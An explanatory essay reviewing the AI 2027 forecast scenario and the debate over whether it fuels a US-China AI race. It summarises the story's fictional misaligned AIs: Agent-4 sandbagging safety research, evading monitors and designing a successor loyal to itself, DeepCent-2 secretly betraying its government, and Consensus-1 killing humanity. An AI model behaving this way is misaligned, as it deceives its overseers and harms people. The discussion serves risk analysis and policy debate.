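# Does AI 2027 fuel the AI race it warns about? The critics and the authors' replies

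## What AI 2027 says and why it has two endings

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. It is a forecast in the form of a story, which follows an American company and its Chinese rival month by month as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story splits in late 2027. In one ending AI destroys humanity, and in the other the United States slows down in time and people survive. Critics soon objected that a warning about a race to build dangerous AI might speed up the race, because investors and governments would read it and act on it.

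Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit and is the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024. *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the project to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated American restrictions on chip exports to China but put them about two years too late. That forecast stopped short of 2027, and the new scenario is its sequel. The other authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips. In episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024, with Kokotajlo supplying the overall vision. Alexander spent the least time on the project, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging,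 and Lifland thinks this had a lot to do with the scenario's success.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on feedback from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which a group simulates the arrival of advanced AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and opens in April 2027, when the US has a superhuman coding AI and China has a stolen copy. In some games China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Because the race is already under way when play begins, the games can inform a guess about what people do under that pressure, but they are not evidence that the pressure will arise.

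### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to avoid singling out real ones. In late 2025, OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 gives it a "progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next, so the multiplier climbs to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 with Agent-3 in March, 10 by June, and about 50 with Agent-4 in September. The multiplier covers only algorithms. The supply of chips grows at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

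In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary, who has distrusted software companies until now, starts to nationalise AI research and concentrates chips at a site beside a nuclear power plant. His spies expect only one chance to steal an OpenBrain model and are unsure whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. The US President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August China is two months behind and short of chips, so it has reason to want an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not take up its overtures.

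Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI 2027 attributes this to Agent-4's training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but outside a few checkable subjects the process cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. As a result, Agent-4 likes succeeding and pushing AI research forward, and it treats its rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

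OpenBrain finds evidence against Agent-4, but no proof. The older Agent-3, now a monitor, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when random noise disturbs their workings, as though the undisturbed copies were using their intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, and the leadership is interested, but DeepCent is just two months behind and a pause by one side alone "could hand the AI lead to China". In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The website then has the reader choose between two endings.

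### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, members of Congress and military leaders are taking Agent-5's advice.

An episode before that, in November, matters for the later dispute over China. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, frightened by Chinese safety researchers, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods.

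During 2028, each side's AI persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories. The countries make peace in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The public believes Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish, but it inherits the aims of the two misaligned AIs it replaces. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories and solar panels, it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

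### The slowdown ending

In this ending, the same 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and asks isolated copies of the model the same questions until they contradict one another. This leads OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that humans can read, so it cannot plot without someone noticing. Safer-1 is also slower, with a multiplier of 20, where Agent-4 had reached 70.

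The slowdown that follows is limited. OpenBrain is the only company that slows down for the sake of safety, and DeepCent carries on and draws level by December. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. China now wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war. Diplomats discuss a joint pause and ways to verify one, but reach no agreement because neither government trusts the other or wants to look weak. In February 2028 the President hears three options (hold back, race, or make a deal) and chooses to race. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, compared with December 2027 in the race ending,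 so the vote to slow down delays it by about four months.

The four months are enough, because Safer-2 and its successors turn out to be aligned. China's leaders suspect that their AI has the same defect as Agent-4, but they cannot stop without falling further behind, so they settle for a quick safety method that barely reduces performance, and it fails. In July 2028 the misaligned DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray its government to Safer-4, the American superintelligence. The two divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4, and draft a peace treaty as cover. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story. Both countries then install chips that can run only a new AI designed to enforce the deal. Around 2030 protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them, and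 a bloodless coup leads to elections. A world government forms under United Nations branding, with the United States obviously in control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI ever gives up that power.

A reader could conclude from this ending that caution saves the world, or equally that caution works for the country with the most chips.

### Why there are two

The race ending came first, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they were not trying to reach any particular outcome. They then added a more hopeful ending "starting from roughly the same premises". They explain in a footnote that it was harder to write because they had to get to a good result from a bad position. Lifland told AXRP that the team also wanted to know what success would look like if it happened, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of doom than they were.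 They tried for a while to write a hopeful ending that did not depend on fixing the AI in two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

So the hopeful ending relies on luck, as AI 2027 acknowledges. In a box at the branching point, headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", it endorses the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but does not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. The authors promised their own recommendations later and published them in July 2026 as AI 2040: Plan A, which calls for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

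The introduction extends the disclaimer to the whole work: AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its goal is predictive accuracy. In footnote 4, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", they add, and they hope the story does not come true. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely through its own effect on its surroundings, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that makes itself less likely. The usual example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and so causes the failure. The authors would presumably like their prophecy to be self-refuting, and there is little reason to doubt their sincerity.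 But their motives don't settle what effect the forecast has, since someone can start a rumour about a bank without wanting it to fail.

### What the year in the title means

The modal year for an event is the most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 per cent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 per cent. This forecaster sees a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

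Kokotajlo's median estimate for the runaway acceleration of AI research was 2027 when the project began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten at the launch. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and also, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they could imagine.

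The authors explained in footnote 1 that the story depicts "something like our mode" and that their medians were longer, but a footnote is easy to miss when the year is in the title. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know when AI like that in the story would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year at publication. The details of the plot are less certain still. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the broad features right, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in specifics they knew to be unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

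### Two separate charges

Critics argue that AI 2027 fuels the race in two ways. First, it creates hype by making superintelligence look near and certain, which attracts money and talent that bring superintelligence nearer. People who believe the story invest in chips or join AI laboratories. Second, it encourages governments to try to beat China. An official who reads that Chinese spies steal an American model and that DeepCent stays two months behind would conclude that the United States must not stop.

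The hype charge depends on the date and on how sure the authors sound, so the difference between mode and median matters to it. If the whole story were set in 2045, that charge would be much weaker, but the charge about China would barely change because it depends on the plot. The two also need different evidence. To support the hype charge, someone would have to show that the forecast influenced investment or careers. The charge about China depends on what officials took from the story, and the most prominent of them is Vice President JD Vance, whom Rodriguez and Cox count among its millions of readers.

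## The charge that the forecast is hype that helps to make itself true

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, a leading AI company, posted an objection to AI 2027 soon after reading it. She objected mainly to the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately, not to the date, because she thought such attempts were "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on this in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation.

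### A future that looks fixed

Huang argues that the authors stress their credentials as forecasters and then tell one very detailed story, which leads readers who haven't thought much about AI to believe that something like it is bound to happen. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten fits this description. It opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and the line "He got it all right", which Alexander soon takes back. The authors put their hope that the story won't come true in a footnote. Huang objects that people who think the future is settled stop looking for ways to change it. This especially bothers her because many readers of AI 2027 work in AI and have some say in what happens. A friend of hers in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing and discouraging.

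Huang wanted AI 2027 to explain what drives AI progress and where people could redirect it. The scenario identifies only one such choice, the committee's 6–4 vote, which two members could reverse by changing their minds. Huang found it bleak that the fate of the universe should depend on two people.

Part of the problem comes from the method. AI 2027 builds its story by repeatedly choosing the likeliest next step, so it leaves out interruptions that its authors expect. The story therefore runs more smoothly and faster than they think the world will, and readers who take that smoothness for a finding are misled. A writer called Yitzi published a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion in AI research into the next decade. In their round-up of reactions to AI 2027, the authors agreed that this could happen. They explained that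 if each such shock has a 30 per cent chance, none of them belongs in a story made of likely events, yet at least one will probably occur. With three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Lifland half conceded to AXRP that the story was too smooth, saying that perhaps they should have put in more crazy events.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a similar complaint about all talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. It objects that such talk gives AGI a "veneer of inevitability". The institute argues that if people believe another company will build AGI when one doesn't, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists.

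### Good news for investors

Huang worries mostly about the forecast's effect on people who might have acted, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, worries about its effect on investors. Marcus mostly approves of the authors' aim, which he takes to be frightening people into acting, but he thinks they are achieving the opposite. He argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic want the public to believe that AGI is imminent, because that belief helps them raise enormous sums. In his view, an outside group skilled at science fiction is now spreading the belief for them, through what he calls "practically marketing materials", and distracting people from the flaws in the companies' own story.

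A harsher version of the charge treats AI 2027 as a funding pitch for OpenAI. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion, so it depends on investors who expect its future models to earn far more than its present ones. The scenario's shakiest assumptions are the ones that would be worth most to such a company: one American firm stays a few months ahead of everyone else, its AI takes over its research, and vast revenue follows. The charge doesn't require anyone to be lying, since Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI in protest at its conduct and still shared its view of the future.

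This is a weak argument that the forecast is false. An epidemiologist who warns of an epidemic helps the firms that sell the vaccine, and may well be right. AI 2027 would also be an odd sales pitch, since in one ending OpenBrain's AI kills the company's shareholders. The slowdown ending is kinder to OpenBrain but still gives the government a large say in the firm. The argument does give a reason to check those particular assumptions more carefully than the rest, because people around OpenAI had a strong incentive to find them convincing.

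### From a reader to an earlier superintelligence

The forecast can bring superintelligence closer only if someone with money or skill reads it, believes it, and then invests in AI or joins a laboratory instead of, say, campaigning for a pause. That money or work must also be additional to what would have come anyway, and it must speed up development.

Huang argues for the first step at length and then partly undermines it. She thinks the story reads too much like science fiction to persuade the general public and offers too little to people already in AI, which leaves "someone weirdly in between who works in tech". Her interviewer disagreed, saying a newcomer might find it compelling. But even the audience Huang describes could do harm, because people in technology who are open to the idea but not yet convinced are the ones who might invest or change jobs.

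Huang connects belief with action through the example of venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money that then makes the product win its market. This certainly happens, but beating rival products is easier than making a new technology possible. Critics can find a better argument in the authors' reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued that investment would not keep growing unless companies deployed their AI quickly and successfully. The authors answered that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so that the explosion in AI research needs, and noted that the company Safe Superintelligence had a $30 billion valuation without ever having made a product. If investors' expectations can fund that decisive year, anything that raises those expectations matters. But the authors had in mind demonstrations of working AI, which are much more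 persuasive than a story on a website.

Believing a forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it less likely to come true. Huang's interviewer imagined an alarmed reader of AI 2027 writing to Congress. She also mentioned the suggestion that forecasts of an easy win for Hillary Clinton in 2016 kept some of Clinton's supporters at home, which would make those forecasts self-refuting, though she admitted that nobody can show it. The same forecast could push an investor and a voter in different directions, and neither Huang nor Marcus tries to work out which effect is larger.

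They also do not try to show that AI 2027 attracted any money that would not have been invested anyway, and Marcus names no investor whom the scenario influenced. Lifland and Kokotajlo note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that OpenAI was already valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared. Its investors had heard the case for imminent AGI from the company itself.

The last step is awkward for Marcus in a different way, because he doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence at all. He supposes that the scenario needs eight separate things to happen, gives each a 5 per cent chance, and multiplies these to get about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation proves little, because he treats the eight as independent "for simplicity", but an AI that really did speed up research would make every later step more likely. Any sufficiently detailed story also has a tiny probability,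 including the one that turns out to be true. Still, if his doubts are right, extra money cannot buy superintelligence in a few years, and the hype cannot make itself true. It can still waste money, strengthen a few companies and take funding from research into safer kinds of AI, all of which Marcus fears, but a forecast can do this harm while being false. The more AI 2027 exaggerates, the less it can help to make itself true, so a critic who makes both complaints has to say how far each one goes. Huang avoids this problem because she never claims that the predicted future is impossible.

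### What the authors reply

The short reply, in footnote 4, is that predicting something does not mean wanting it. Kokotajlo gave Huang a longer reply when they discussed her post online. By her account, he said the team did not expect to have that much influence, and that a positive vision and policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. She reported that he also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to quietly use their influence.

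Huang thought that he underrated his influence, and the attention the scenario received supports her view. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, in August 2026 that the scenario "went mega viral". Huang had also asked why the team didn't wait and publish the forecast and the recommendations together. AI 2040: Plan A answers her question about what the team wants instead, but it came out fifteen months after AI 2027, and until then most readers had only the forecast.

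The authors' better defence is that people cannot avoid a danger nobody describes. Lifland told AXRP that others had talked about an AI takeover without working out how one would go, and that a story makes the problem feel more real than an abstract argument does. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who expects the world to muddle through should have to describe how that would happen, and that AI 2027 may be what muddling through looks like. Silence wouldn't have been neutral, because AI companies were already saying publicly that they meant to build superintelligence, and without independent forecasts the public would hear about it mainly from the people selling it.

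That defence justifies describing the danger, but it is a weaker justification for presenting it as a single line of events with a year in the title. Huang and her interviewer suggested a branching version, in which readers could change a decision and see where it led. This would carry the same warning, and readers would be less likely to see the outcome as inevitable. It would also have been much more work, and the team had trouble writing even one plausible happy ending.

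The authors hoped that other people would supply the branches. Taylor Gordon Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander as wanting a scenario "concrete and detailed enough that people will say no, that's totally wrong" and then write their own. Lunt did exactly this. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited sceptics to bet. By its first round-up it had confirmed two bets, both small:

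- Diego Basch gets $100 if AI has not reached the level of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and pays $100 if it has.
- Jan Kulveit pays $800 if AI 2027 proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, and gets $100 if it does not.

The second bet is worth taking if the team thinks it has more than a one in nine chance of winning. The colleague who wrote it up still complained that they were "basically giving money away to Jan", which people would be unlikely to say if they were trying to present their forecast as certain. A hundred dollars is too little to change anyone's behavior, but the bets commit the authors to a public verdict. They don't answer Huang's objection, because she was not accusing the authors of being careless about accuracy.

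The invitation to write alternative scenarios was less successful. Lifland told AXRP that the scenarios were less exciting than the team had hoped, and that he was disappointed by how little good work built on AI 2027, particularly given the attention it received. The title also led more people than he had expected to focus on the year 2027. He still thought the effect was good. Many readers had moved "in the right direction", towards thinking that AI could advance quickly, and people who came to AI safety through the scenario probably understood the threat better than they otherwise would have. These are Lifland's impressions, and he has a reason to view the results favourably. Marcus could agree that readers moved in this direction and object to exactly that, since he says the companies are selling the belief that AI could advance quickly.

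### How the forecast has done so far

People who call a forecast hype usually mean that it exaggerates, which can be checked. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the numerical predictions, averaged across categories, ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75 per cent, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. They judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

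| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

Two other results are less favorable to the scenario. The authors had published a graph of the length of coding task that AI can complete, and it contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model implied but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. The second result is more serious because it concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, on which the whole plot depends. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated this speed-up at the outset. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

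At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas the scenario fits it into 2027. At 75 per cent, superintelligence would arrive near the end of 2028, about a year later than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a slower transition, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Marcus had said that the scenario was almost certainly too early "by years if not decades". The early record suggests a much smaller error, though none of this shows that the transition will happen.

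The authors have also moved their forecasts both later and earlier, which people trying to create hype would be unlikely to do. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 at publication to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for another milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

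Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, whom readers had accused of believing company hype. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

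AI 2027 did exaggerate the speed of progress in 2025, but "hype" is too strong a word for its record that year. The exaggeration was noticeable but not ridiculous, and the usual mistake at the time was to expect too little.

### Why a good record does not settle it

A forecast that comes true because people acted on it scores as well as one that comes true because the forecaster had good foresight. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, is accurate even if it causes the failure. The grading therefore counts against Marcus's claim that the story is far-fetched, but it doesn't address Huang's claim that the forecast helps to make itself true. A bad score wouldn't have ruled out self-fulfilment either, since a forecast could speed up superintelligence by a month and still predict it years too early.

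Benchmark scores from the summer of 2025 provide almost no evidence about the scenario's influence, because a website published in April had little time to affect models released by August. Valuations are more useful because they depend directly on what investors expect, so an effect of hype should show up there early. OpenAI's valuation lagged behind the scenario's forecast, while its revenue, which comes from customers, ran slightly ahead. This counts a little against the idea that the scenario inflated investors' expectations, but it is one company in one year, and nobody knows what the valuation would have been without AI 2027.

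The company leaders in Todd's review are a harder case because they both know and decide what their laboratories work on. Their inside knowledge would explain their good record, but when a chief executive predicts a more capable model within a year and then pays for it, the prediction is partly a plan. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have no laboratory or such budget, so they could affect the date only through other people's decisions.

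## The charge that it teaches governments to beat China

Governments make some of those decisions. AI 2027 was written to warn them about AI escaping human control, but critics say it leaves them worried mainly about China.

### What the plot rewards

Much of the suspense in AI 2027 comes from DeepCent closing in on OpenBrain. A contest between superpowers is easier to make engaging than a flaw in how a company trains its model.

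Which side ends up with a safe AI matters more. DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings, while OpenBrain's is misaligned in one and aligned in the other. Humanity can therefore survive in AI 2027 only through an American AI, so a reader who wants safety and a reader who wants an American victory can support the same policy. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is able to stop and rebuild partly because the President hands it most of its American competitors' computing power. An official could coherently conclude that the United States should race now to build the largest lead it can, then give up some of that lead later for safety.

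The story also contains a good answer to this charge. China races in both endings, so its behaviour can't explain why people survive in one and die in the other. The difference is the American committee's vote. In the race ending, the United States stays ahead and its people die anyway, and a Chinese superintelligence doesn't conquer an overly cautious America in either ending. DeepCent's failure isn't especially Chinese, since OpenBrain settles for the same kind of quick fix in the race ending. If DeepCent had been two months ahead, its leaders would have faced the same temptation as OpenBrain's.

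"America must win" is a misreading of AI 2027, but an easy one to make. Nobody in the scenario survives by being careful while behind in the race, and the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement only once superintelligent AIs are advising them both. The scenario contains no alternative to racing that humans carry out by themselves.

### An incompetent government

Kokotajlo replied that the government in AI 2027 is incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. He said the team was working on a new branch to show what a competent government would do.

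This description fits the race ending, where the President goes along with OpenBrain's leaders, but not the slowdown ending, where the same officials vote for caution, reorganise the industry and end up in control of a world government. In the comments on *AGI probably not 2027*, a LessWrong critique of the forecast, one reader granted that *AI 2027* depicts some capture and incompetence but found the executive branch's foresight implausible. Officials who read the scenario are also unlikely to see its government as incompetent if that government wins.

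In October 2025 Kokotajlo was blunter with Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" that people should not aim for, and he expected competition between the US and China to override normal safety considerations. Ross Douthat's *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a *New York Times* podcast released on 15 May, had also discussed the arms race. Douthat, a political commentator, told Kokotajlo that the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts about the future before work and children distracted him.

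### Whether a lead buys safety

The savings policy assumes that a country can use up its lead and end up safe. Max Harms doubts this in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He works at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He admires the forecast but considers the race ending the only realistic one and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. He doesn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind. He expects that a country that stopped and rolled back its models would be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and start again. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely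 hard to get.

Harms also expects a stronger China than AI 2027 does. He would not be surprised if, after about six months of centralising its laboratories, China had matched or passed the United States by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. Harms sees this as a reason not to hurry, though a hawk could quote it as a reason to do so. The forecast supports Harms, because the United States may have no lead to use.

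He also addresses the worry that documents like AI 2027 help bring about a bad future. He agrees that people must not assume that they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and the race ending seems truer to him. He argues that to abandon the race, people need common knowledge of why racing is a bad strategy, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other side does too. He thinks AI 2027 helps with that. It does if readers take that lesson from the story, but the critics dispute that they do.

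In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection to relying on a lead. He accepts the scenario's rapid technological progress for the sake of argument and asks why only the leading AI seems to benefit from it. In the race ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people are nearly defenceless against a biological weapon.

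Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population with no immunity. These defences would bring the average down to one or fewer, so the disease could not keep spreading. Buterin makes similar arguments about secure software and about personal AIs that help their owners resist manipulation. He argues that the defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

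But somebody other than the leading AI has to build and run these defences. Buterin therefore thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, and that a "we must race to beat China" mentality among American laboratories adds to the danger. If the leader's AI is misaligned, its lead leaves everyone else unable to resist. That makes the slowdown ending look more dangerous, since in it the President shuts down the American projects that might have kept OpenBrain's AI in check.

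Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin's essay point by point and accepted parts of it. Buterin had worried about the assumption that the only path forward is to build one AI hegemon and make sure it is aligned, and Kokotajlo replied, "I agree here!" He wanted international coordination to govern AGI, and said this would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He also thought a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story.

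Kokotajlo still did not think Buterin's defences would save anyone in the race ending. By that point all the superintelligences are misaligned, so they would design the air filters and could quietly leave out whatever would stop them. Even if a rival AI were aligned, he feared that a six-month lead would probably be too big for it to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment work to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied in the comments that a six-month delay seems fine if both an AI takeover and the spread of physical defences take years. He also saw Buterin's view as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

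Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how quickly a lead becomes decisive, but neither view gives much support to the policy of building a lead now and using it later for alignment work. If Kokotajlo is right, the two-month lead that the United States has in August 2027 of the scenario is too short for that work. On Davidson's view, a few months matter much less, so there is less reason to race for them. A hawk could still answer that the United States should aim for a lead of years.

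### Alexander's case for safety inside the race

Alexander thinks America roughly has such a lead. In his first post on the subject, *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), published five days after the scenario, he predicted how the argument over China would go. He expected people to be frightened of AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to then come under intense pressure to step in. He thought this would be bad for people who want a pause, because the reply would be that America can't let China's automated hackers get ahead of its own.

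In the same post, Alexander compared superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. If the United States is about to get superintelligence three months before China, he argued, China has a reason to do something dramatic first, such as attacking American data centres. At best, he wrote, this danger creates an opportunity for a deal, perhaps including a peaceful international AI project. So at least one author saw from the start that the forecast's logic could work against a pause, and that a narrow lead might be dangerous.

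In November 2025 Alexander responded to people who oppose AI safety regulation because they think it would help China. His *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that the US has ten times as much computing power as China, which he takes to be worth one to two years. He then works out the cost of laws like California's SB 53, which would have large AI companies disclose their safety policies and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. He puts the testing at about $25 million, which would add about 0.1 per cent to the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1 per cent, and he allows another 1 per cent for further safety demands. A 2 per cent rise in training costs would reduce the tenfold US lead to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

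Alexander argues that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage. He cites projections by the think tank Institute for Progress that in 2026 the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing exports could reduce that to about twice as much. He adds that some safety rules might help America's position, since making it hard for an AI to break out of a data centre also makes it hard for Chinese spies to break in.

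Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. His main objection is that compliance also slows down employees who don't work on it. Facebook's legal department makes up about 2.5 per cent of its staff (2,000 of 80,000), but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He also doubts that China will settle for staying a year or two behind. The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party has a record of redirecting capital quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity.

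Krishnan then lists five uncertainties, such as how fast AI takes off and how hard alignment is, and gives each four possible levels. This makes 1,024 possible worlds, and he thinks Alexander's argument works in only some of them. The count proves little, since the worlds are not equally likely and Krishnan had an AI model choose the probabilities. His objection about friction is stronger. But even if safety rules added 10 per cent to the cost of training, a tenfold lead would only fall to about 9.1 times. Krishnan is right about the outcome only if friction is much worse than that, or the lead is much less durable than Alexander believes.

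Alexander's essay doesn't answer the charge against AI 2027, because it assumes the race. In a footnote, he takes "the race framework as a given" for the purposes of the post. Near the end he goes further and writes that people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because they do not want dictators to have superintelligence. He argues that modest safety rules would do little to hurt that effort. This is probably true, and useful to an official who already wants to beat China, but it gives that official no reason to reconsider the goal.

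It also covers much smaller measures than those in the scenario. If ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, as Alexander estimates, the four-month delay in the slowdown ending would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead. He points out that most advocates of a full pause want a treaty that includes China. But he argues that a treaty that stopped only AI development would let China catch up during the pause, because it is still learning to make advanced chips. He thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chip development, compensate the US in some other way, or wait five to ten years.

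### A plan that needs China's agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is the authors' attempt to design such a treaty. They announced it on 9 July 2026 as what they think should happen, "not what *will* happen". In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

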